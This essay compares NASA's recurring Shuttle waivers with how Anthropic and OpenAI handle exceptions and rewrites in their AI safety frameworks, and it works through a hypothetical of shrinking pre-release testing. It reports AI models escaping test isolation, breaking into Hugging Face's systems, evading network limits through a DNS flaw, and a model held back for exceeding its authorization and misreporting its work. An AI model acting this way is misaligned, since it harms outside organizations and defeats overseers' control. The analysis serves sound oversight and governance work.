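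Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) reported that NASA had put the flight in the same category as Challenger and Columbia. The comparison needs care because nobody was hurt, and NASA based the classification on the loss of maneuverability and the financial damage. Isaacman was also describing incomplete investigations rather than a recorded waiver renewed before each flight.

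Still, the case shows a limit of independent approval, because an official outside the program can reject a weak explanation only if they know the hardware well enough to recognize one. The first root cause the investigators listed was that NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to learn what it needed to know to certify the spacecraft. Isaacman also said that NASA had let its desire for two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering decisions.

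### Controls on repetition and controls on approval

NASA's controls can be sorted by what they required when the same problem came back.

| Control | What happened when a problem recurred |
|---|---|
| Cancelling all waivers after 1986 | Nothing, because it was a single review prompted by the accident |
| Reassessing a launch criterion after each waiver | Each waiver reopened the rule itself |
| Resolving an In-Flight Anomaly before the next launch | Managers had to explain the recurrence, unless they declared no anomaly |
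| Safety office sign-off | Another official signed |
| Technical authority approval | An official outside the program had to agree |
| Removing obsolete waivers | Nothing, though the remaining waivers were easier to see |

Only the reassessment of launch criteria and the anomaly rule made recurrence itself a reason to reconsider. The anomaly rule predated the 1986 reforms and could have stopped the flights that continued despite foam loss, but the managers it was meant to restrain could decide when it applied. Technical authority adds more than a signature when the person approving a waiver is independent and knows the system. It would be more effective against recurring waivers if repeat requests also required new evidence or a decision by someone more senior.

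## Repeated exceptions in AI developers' safety reviews: the public record

Companies that build advanced AI models review them for danger before release, mostly under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company needs before it goes ahead with a model that has those capabilities.

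A developer that cannot meet one of its own requirements can fix the problem, stop, or grant itself an exception, as NASA could with the field joint in 1983. Because the developer wrote the requirement, it can also change it so that no exception is needed. The cases here involve only Anthropic and OpenAI, so they do not show how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI handle exceptions.

### Who can approve an exception

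The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has no waiver clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and whether to go ahead. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. If its case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

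Anthropic promises to report any noteworthy departure, even a temporary one, from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, usually in a later report. This is the closest either company comes to an exception register. But Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and six months can pass between reports. The six flights for which Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint all launched within 167 days, so a company reporting every six months might not have disclosed the first waiver until after the sixth launch.

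A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had something closer to a waiver clause. If a model needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and Anthropic could not put them in place at once, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could. The exception would have ended once the safeguards were in place, but the clause set no deadline for them.

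Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews each covered release and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

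OpenAI's framework also includes an explicit exception that lets the company loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

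| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to go ahead? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Who else has a say? | Board and Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | The board can reverse the decision |
| Does an accepted risk expire? | No set date | No set date |
| What must the company disclose? | Noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described | Safeguards loosened because of a rival, and its reasons for major releases |
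| What happens to reports of noncompliance? | Board gets quarterly updates, public notice is optional | Company investigates, with no promise to publish |

OpenAI's acceptance of a risk can therefore work like NASA's standing waiver. The company writes a Safeguards Report on a model's protections, and later releases need no new review if that report already addresses their risks. Unlike the 1983 waiver, the framework sets conditions for another review. OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, and a significant change in how people can use a model can require a new report.

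In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on reporting serious safety incidents and on changing the framework. OpenAI (2026) said the document shows how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Incident reports would not necessarily reveal exceptions, because a company can set a requirement aside many times before anything goes wrong, just as Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint six times without losing a Shuttle.

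By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, which made the group responsible for reviewing every covered release. The wording may have changed only because it covers a wider range of decisions, including some about training, but outsiders can't tell from it which decisions the group reviews.

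### Waivers for a single release

Neither company appears to have announced a formal waiver of a safety requirement for one release. The nearest documented examples are four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list on its public page of policy updates:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
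- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy without first updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one subject area, its tests were not designed to give the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy called for.

Anthropic said all four posed minimal risk. The third deserves the most attention because a test that does not bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated the model's ability by much, and it had recorded the gap in an internal report.

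Anthropic found these departures from the rules when it looked back. It did not describe anyone approving them beforehand, whereas Mulloy's office approved each of his waivers in advance. Such a lapse can be harder to control than a waiver, because nobody has to give a reason before going ahead.

A more serious possible case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that a model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's own criteria for "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. If Calvin was right, OpenAI had, knowingly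 or not, continued developing a model that did not meet one of the framework's requirements.

His claim depends on how one reads the criteria. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A real break-in is strong evidence of ability, but people could disagree about how well protected the target was.

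OpenAI acted more cautiously with its next model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet made a final classification. OpenAI thus restricted work on suspicion of danger, whereas Marshall's managers had wanted proof before they would stop.

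### Requirements the developers rewrote

Rewritten rules are much easier to document, because both companies publish their frameworks.

| Date | Company | What it changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Doubled the evaluation interval to six months | Short deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to loosen safeguards if a rival lacks them | A rival's release could limit how much OpenAI's safeguards reduce risk |
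| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must stop | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |

The last and largest change was a complete rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the 2024 version, the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels (Anthropic, 2024). It justified the rewrite by citing a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone loses influence and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

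Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so by its own account it was preparing for a future conflict with its pledge. It did not name a model that the old rule would have stopped. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It also promises to match competitors if all those at the frontier have strong safety measures. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

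In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had basically given up hard barriers to release and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable. But he thought openly withdrawing a commitment was more honest than silently breaking it or changing the policy just before a release. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is one person's memory of private conversations, though it fits the public wording of 2024.

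Mowshowitz is right that an open rewrite is better than a quiet waiver. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, while Level II never saw Mulloy's waivers. But a rewrite also resembles the closure of the O-ring files, because once a company removes a requirement, it no longer has to record its failures to meet that requirement.

The change of October 2024 is smaller but follows a missed requirement more closely. Anthropic overran a three-month interval by three days and responded by doubling the interval to six months. Its reason was that the extra days had produced better tests. The policy also calls for an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. But better tests do not show that a model's abilities change slowly enough to wait six months. Anthropic dealt with three of its four lapses at least partly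 by revising the policy, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

OpenAI's 2025 revision drew similar criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. That summary omits the conditions on the exception, including the public acknowledgement. OpenAI also removed the "medium" level from the framework, saying that it had not been part of the operational work. This explanation is puzzling because Fortune described that level as the limit for release.

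Another news report, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), connected the revision to commercial pressure to release models quickly and noted that critics had accused OpenAI of lowering its safety standards. Fortune reported that experts were split. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praised the clearer structure and the new attention to models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

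OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the updated framework as simpler, with two thresholds, High and Critical. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before it had any Critical model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by 19 August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

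### Breaches that recurred during testing

The 2026 breaches resemble the O-ring damage more than the policy changes do, because the developers' controls failed to prevent an incident they were meant to stop, and then a similar one occurred. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing.

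OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. The company also admitted that its earlier safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

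By 10 August, OpenAI's new measures included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. On 20 September, a research model in training got past the network restrictions. It exploited a flaw in the setup of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a November article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. CBS News also reported that OpenAI had disclosed in late September that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies.

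OpenAI's case partly parallels mission 51-B. After that flight's nozzle seal failed, Mulloy's project relied on a stronger leak check, but gas still got past the primary ring in joints that had passed the check. OpenAI tightened its isolation after July, and a model still got out in September. In both cases, the second event was less severe than the first but showed that the remedy was incomplete.

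The 20 September incident was a recurrence if the problem is defined as a model leaving the environment meant to contain it, since this was the second time that had happened in about two months. The reported facts do not show a repeat if the problem is defined more narrowly, as a model attacking another company. Marshall's staff faced the same choice of definition when they treated a leak, rather than erosion, as the problem to prevent. The wider definition is better for a safety review because a model has to get out before it can attack anyone.

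OpenAI responded very differently from Mulloy. It stopped work after each event and changed its controls again. By November it was training its most advanced models without live internet access, and it no longer relied on isolation alone. IT之家 also described a new "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes make escape harder and limit what a model can do after it escapes.

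The public accounts do not make clear who approved the restarts or what evidence they required. Glaese described a condition for resuming work in August, not just a date. But after September, an outside reader cannot compare the reasons for restarting with those given a month or so earlier, the comparison that would reveal a recurring exception.

Critics disagree about how much the incidents should slow the industry. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, said the leading developers were not doing enough to manage risks that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". Both were talking about AI risk in general, so their views are of little help in judging whether OpenAI was right to resume training after the 11-day halt.

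### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users.

Jain also described a trade-off. A model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up when a task becomes difficult, which OpenAI calls laziness, while one that keeps going may exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, an improvement customers would notice. OpenAI turned it down because of a fault that customers might accept until it caused harm.

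The refusal resembles NASA's decision to roll STS-9 back from the pad in 1983 and replace a suspect nozzle. The STS-9 record, however, shows the faulty part, the repair and the reason the next launch was safe. OpenAI has explained what kind of behavior fell short, but Jain's statement gave no measurement of it and no passing score. If a later version passes, outsiders will not be able to tell from that statement whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard.

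In November, OpenAI described holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as something it does when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds more like a postponement than a final rejection. The decision is still good evidence that the company's review can stop a release. By contrast, Lawrence Wear told the Rogers Commission that he had never refused to waive a launch constraint.

### "Normalization of deviance" in writing about AI

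Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way groups come to accept departures from their own expected performance, and several writers have applied the idea to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uses the term for "the gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs", especially in systems that let a large language model (LLM) take actions. He argues that designers should treat such a model as an unreliable and untrusted part of the system.

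The software developer Simon Willison endorsed the comparison in a December 2025 post, also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He was worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. He wondered whether anyone would care as long as no such attack had caused headline-grabbing economic harm.

Both describe a real way that risk builds up, but one broader than the process Vaughan documented. At NASA, engineers set a limit on erosion, inspectors found damage beyond what they had expected, and managers accepted it in a document that later decisions cited. Rehberger's definition requires none of these steps. People can trust an unreliable system more each month without ever setting a limit on that trust. Starbuck and Milliken's account of how success makes people more confident fits this better.

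Evidence that a limit had moved would be a series of rules, each looser than the one before. For example, a company might require a person to approve every command an AI agent runs, then let the agent run some commands without approval because nothing had gone wrong, and later cite that decision to justify removing approval altogether.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum essay, draws a different lesson from NASA. It praises the agency for stopping after the Apollo 1 fire despite intense competition with the Soviet Union, and it cites Challenger as the cautionary example. But NASA also stopped after Challenger, for more than two and a half years. A harder test is whether an organization stops for a warning before anyone has died. OpenAI did better on that test with its pauses in August and September than Marshall did with its six waivers, although the first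 pause came after OpenAI's models had already broken into another company.

The developers' own rule changes are better evidence of moving limits than these essays. For example, on 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the company's threshold for AI that automates AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, including that threshold.

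Anthropic has revised the new version of the threshold twice. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. In April the company specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This is harder to satisfy, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed.

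Both revisions resolved an uncertainty in a way that makes a model less likely to cross the threshold. Crossing it triggers mandatory outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and makes Anthropic's remaining promises to delay relevant. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the changes. It wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. Its change log also lists no model that had crossed the threshold as previously worded, so the limit changed without the unexpected result that comes first in Vaughan's sequence.

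The longer evaluation interval of 2024 matches her sequence more closely, since a missed limit led to a looser one. However, the change followed a single overrun of three days rather than a repeated pattern.

Other changes made standards stricter. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold that would have required a similar analysis. In April 2026 it gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's controls on training were much stricter in November 2026 than in July. These examples are evidence that neither company has only loosened its standards, but they do not show whether managers make exceptions to the stricter rules.

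### What outsiders cannot count

Neither company's framework provides for a public register of exceptions with the reason, approver, expiry and outcome of each, so outsiders cannot tell how many times either company has set aside the same requirement. Sally Ride had to ask a NASA manager a similar question at a public hearing, and he did not know the answer.

Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, but the company says only that it "may" tell the public about a confirmed violation with a material safety risk. If it publishes none in a year, readers cannot tell whether there were any. The policy also requires an outside review about once a year, which covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether the results were safe. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, so they may be able to spot a repeated departure that outsiders cannot.

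OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret without knowing how many other doubtful models its reviewers considered. A single refusal would suggest a strict review if there were three doubtful models in total, but a lenient one if there were 30. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major releases, but readers would also need to know which of the released models had fallen short of a requirement before leadership accepted the remaining risk.

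These gaps leave the public record skewed as well as incomplete. Policy rewrites are easy to find. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy, five of them from February to July 2026. A breach of another company's systems is also likely to become public, since the victim has reasons to report it. But a waiver signed inside a company, for a model that causes no visible harm, may leave no public trace. The lack of known waivers at Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that neither has granted any.

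## Testing a recurring waiver in an AI release review

A reviewer inside an AI company, or an outside auditor with access to its files, can see waivers that the public cannot. The hardest waivers to judge are those granted repeatedly, each time with a signature, a written reason and a harmless outcome.

Suppose a company requires outside experts to test each new model for 21 days before release. It has released 12 models and excused eight of them from the full period. The head of product releases signed every waiver, and no release has led to a known serious incident. The company now wants to release a thirteenth model after five days of testing.

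| Release | Days of outside testing | Written reason for the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 21 each | No waiver |
| 3 | 18 | Testers finished their planned work early |
| 4 | 21 | No waiver |
| 5 | 15 | Minor update to release 4, with no higher scores on tests of dangerous abilities |
| 6 | 14 | Only one day less than release 5 |
| 7 | 21 | No waiver |
| 8 | 10 | No incidents after release 6 |
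| 9 | 9 | In line with recent releases |
| 10 | 7 | New automated tests cover more ground each day |
| 11 | 6 | No incidents after releases 8 to 10 |
| 12 | 5 | Close to the period accepted for release 11 |

An auditor who checked only that each waiver had a signature and a reason would pass all eight. The reviewer has to compare those eight with one another to judge the ninth request.

### How often, and how far from the rule

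The company has waived the 21-day rule for two-thirds of its releases, including three of the first six and five of the last six. Every release after the seventh has gone out early, so the rule no longer describes what the company does. The reviewer should also check what the company counts as a release, because it could keep a new model out of these figures by calling it an update.

Each waiver looks like a small change from the one before it. The largest cut in testing time from one waiver to the next was four days, and four of the seven cuts were a single day. But the shortfall against the rule grew from three days to 16, so the accepted limit has moved without anyone at the company deciding to move it. Over the eight releases, outside testers got 84 of the 168 days they were due. The testing period shrank every time, which would have a 1 in 40,320 chance of happening if the same eight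 periods came in random order.

The reviewer should therefore compare each request with the original rule. Five days is the same as in release 12, but it is 16 days short of the requirement.

The 21-day rule may itself be too short. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's rules for the most capable models, treats at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations. That period includes designing the tests, running them, and analyzing the results.

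### Whether the reasons rest on new evidence

For releases 3, 5 and 10, the company cited something it had learned about the model or the tests. For the other five, it cited earlier waivers or the lack of incidents. The reviewer can easily check the reason for release 3 by asking the testers whether they had finished. The reason for release 10 could also justify a shorter period for later models, but only if the company showed that the automated tests catch the flaws people used to find in the third week.

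Under the European Commission's code, a company can sometimes rely on the safety of an earlier model. The new model must not raise a materially different risk scenario, have essentially higher benchmark scores, or have any known difference that could materially increase the risk. The earlier model must normally have undergone a full risk assessment.

If the company applied the same standard to its outside tests, release 4 could support release 5, which was a minor update. Release 12 could not support release 13, because release 12 itself was tested for only five days. The company would have to compare release 13 with release 7, the last model tested for the full period. That comparison would probably fail, because newer models are usually more capable.

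The company's own files may contain better evidence. Suppose that outside testers found ten serious flaws in the four models they tested for 21 days, three of them by day 5, six by day 10 and nine by day 18. On those models, an 18-day test would have missed one flaw and a five-day test would have missed seven. Ten flaws are a small sample, and testers who know they have only five days may start with the most dangerous possibilities. Still, the company can use these figures to estimate how many flaws it would miss by stopping early, which it can't do from the lack of incidents after earlier releases.

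### What eight harmless releases can show

The upper bound on risk used earlier for safe Shuttle flights, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is about 31 percent for *n* = 8. Eight releases without serious harm are therefore compatible with almost a one-in-three chance of serious harm per release, although the true risk is probably far lower.

Even the 31 percent figure is too favorable to the company, because the formula assumes that every release carried the same risk. These models differed in ability, and each waived one had less testing than the last. When risks differ, the bound applies only to their average over the eight past releases, not to the risk of the next one. In the extreme case, seven of the releases could have been safe while the eighth had a 95 percent chance of causing harm.

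A fairer calculation would include only the releases that resemble the one under review.

| Past releases treated as comparable | Number | Upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|---|
| All waived releases | 8 | 31% |
| Tested for ten days or less | 5 | 45% |
| Tested for seven days or less | 3 | 63% |
| Tested for five days | 1 | 95% |

Release 13 would get five days of testing, so release 12, in the last row, is the closest match for testing time. A single harmless release is almost no evidence of safety, and release 12 may be a poor comparison if the new model is much more capable.

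### Who could have refused, and for what

The reviewer should ask the head of product releases which test result would have made them refuse each waiver. None of the eight documents includes one. A better waiver would state, before testing began, which result would cancel it. For example, the company would have to complete the full 21 days if testers found any serious flaw in the first five. The European Commission's code similarly requires a company to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold.

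The head of product releases is also responsible for meeting launch dates, and the company has no rule about who can renew a waiver or close the underlying problem. Nobody independent of the launch has to approve either decision. Real companies may have the same gap, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that internal audit was almost entirely absent from the frameworks it compared.

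The reviewer then has to find out why testing keeps running short. Suppose the company announces each launch date before training has finished, so that every delay in training shortens the testing period. It could fix this by setting the launch date only when testers receive the model. If the fix worked, the next few releases would get their 21 days of testing without a waiver. If someone marked the problem as resolved because the testers had agreed to work faster, the company would still be announcing launch dates before training had finished.

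Given this record, the reviewer should refuse the request for release 13. The company could still give the model to a small group of vetted users while testers complete the remaining 16 days of testing. That would also be an exception, but it would limit the harm from any flaw that testers had not yet found.

### Remedies and their costs

An expiry date does little to stop waivers like these from recurring. All eight expired on release, as Lawrence Mulloy's did at launch, and the company wrote new ones. A deadline for the work that the waiver postpones would help more. Testers could complete the missing days after release and report by a fixed date, and the company would withdraw the model if they missed the deadline. But people would be using the model while testers were still looking for flaws, and customers might build products on a model that the company then withdrew.

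A cap on renewals is harder to get around, although its effect depends largely on how the company counts waivers. A limit of two waivers in any 12 releases would have blocked the third waiver, for release 6, when the period was still 14 days. A limit of two in a row would have had no effect until release 10, when the period was seven days. The company could also have reset that count whenever it liked by testing one minor update in full.

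Caps block good waivers as well as bad ones. If release 6 had been an urgent repair to a security flaw, holding it back for another week might have done more harm than releasing it early. The company could avoid this by requiring a decision after two waivers instead of banning a third. It would then have to fix the cause, openly change the rule, or explain to someone more senior why it could do neither.

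Sending every renewal to a more senior person would add a fresh judgment, but senior people would soon have too many waivers to read. If the company had 40 requirements and waived each as often as this one, it would issue about 27 waivers per release. A board that received them all would probably start signing them routinely.

The board could reduce the load by setting thresholds and deciding only when the testing period first fell below 14 days and again when it first fell below seven. In the example, that would have meant two decisions, for releases 8 and 11, instead of seven renewals. Staff could still cut the period almost to a threshold without crossing it, so the board would also need a running count of the waivers.

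*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as a company's employees. A senior employee responsible for safety would oversee the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

Someone who is not responsible for the launch date should decide when to close a problem. That person could keep it open until three consecutive releases have had the full testing period. The list of open problems would grow longer, and the person would need to know the tests well. Charnock and colleagues would give part of this role to outside evaluators, who would publish a report at least every quarter that included any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. If the company marked an item closed in its own files, the public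 could still see it.

All these controls give the company a reason to rewrite the rule. It could avoid needing waivers by cutting the period to five days or requiring outside testing only "where feasible". But a new rule is sometimes right. If automated tests found by day 10 everything that testers used to find by day 21, a ten-day rule would be better than a 21-day rule that nobody followed.

The reviewer should ask what evidence supports the new number and whether that evidence would be convincing if there had been no waivers. The company should also keep reporting each release against the old 21-day period for about a year, because otherwise the change would hide the trend. The European Commission's code requires a changelog of how and why a company changed its framework, but a changelog doesn't record how often the company waived the old rule.

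### Where the comparison with Challenger fails

Mulloy's project knew that the O-rings were burning and accepted the damage. The invented company has accepted knowing less about its models, which is more like skipping the inspection of a recovered booster than flying with a damaged seal. A short test makes the company less likely to find a danger that is already there, so it may have fewer warnings on file because it tested less.

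Inspectors could measure the Shuttle's boosters when they came back, but a model release returns nothing to measure, so the company has to rely on logs, complaints and incident reports, which can be incomplete. The European Commission's code warns that information about the events leading to a serious incident may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of the incident, and it asks companies to keep track of that information beforehand.

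In other ways, the AI company is better placed than NASA was. It still has the model after release, so testers can run the tests they missed, whereas nobody could repeat a seal test on a motor that had already fired. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), because anyone can keep a copy of those.

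Harm from a model may also be discovered late. NASA knew within minutes whether a launch had succeeded and usually within weeks whether the seals had burned, but someone could use a model's help to plan an attack that happens a year later. If only half of the serious harms were known when the company counted its safe releases, the 31 percent bound would double to about 62 percent. The problem is worst for the newest models, which have had the least time for harm to appear and, in the example, the least testing.

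A testing period is also much less exact than a seal tolerance. Engineers could test how much erosion an O-ring would survive, but no comparable experiment shows that a model is safe to release after 21 days and unsafe after 20.

A reviewer can learn little from the number of days an assessment took, as two assessments from 2026 show. In March, one staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that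 were often unreliable. More days would have helped them get through the material but would not have given them the access they lacked.

The reviewer should therefore ask how long testers had, what they could examine, and what they left out. An 18-day test with full access might reveal more than a 21-day test without it, so the waiver for release 3 could have been harmless. This reasoning would be a weak defense of the later waivers unless the company could show that access had improved as the testing period shrank.

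Many real requirements are vaguer still. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to use outside evaluators "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to do so "when available and feasible". A company with a rule like that could skip outside testing altogether without a waiver. An auditor would have to judge whether the testing was appropriate, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, raised a related objection to an Illinois bill on AI audits, saying that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). The objection is reasonable when an auditor has to decide whether a test was good enough, but much weaker when the auditor is counting how many times a company departed from a number it chose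 itself.

### Which laws will require outside audits

Illinois enacted that bill in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it from January 2028, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only US AI law that requires an outside audit. California and New York require large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

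The act's audit section does not mention waivers, but an audit could cover them. The auditor must report material deviations from the requirements, with an explanation and the rationale for each, and must assess the developer's internal controls. If the invented company's framework required 21 days of outside testing without exception, the auditor would probably have to report the eight waivers. If the framework allowed the head of product releases to shorten the period, all eight would comply with it, and the auditor could raise the pattern only as a weakness in the company's controls.

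An audit might also come too late. If the company released a model every month, all eight waivers would fall within about nine months, so the first audit to cover them might come after the last waiver. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly because AI capabilities change quickly.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. This could give outsiders their first regular view of a developer's exceptions, unless the developer redacts them to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must also publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It could still replace the 21-day rule if it disclosed the change this way, and the next audit would apply the new rule.

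*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. The Illinois law limits this influence by prohibiting financial ties between the auditor and the developer and any payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the penalties are small for the companies with the strictest duties, which are developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Latham & Watkins give the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is less than 0.6 percent of such a developer's annual revenue.

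The rules could change before the first audit. Latham & Watkins notes that Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead of its own requirements. A draft federal bill would have the government license organizations to do such audits, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to DLA Piper.

The European Commission's code covers waivers more directly. Companies that sign it must assess their own compliance at least once a year after placing a model on the market, and report in that assessment every instance in which they did not follow their framework, with the reasons. The code also requires outside testing, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early. But the company does the yearly assessment itself, so the people who granted the waivers could also judge them.
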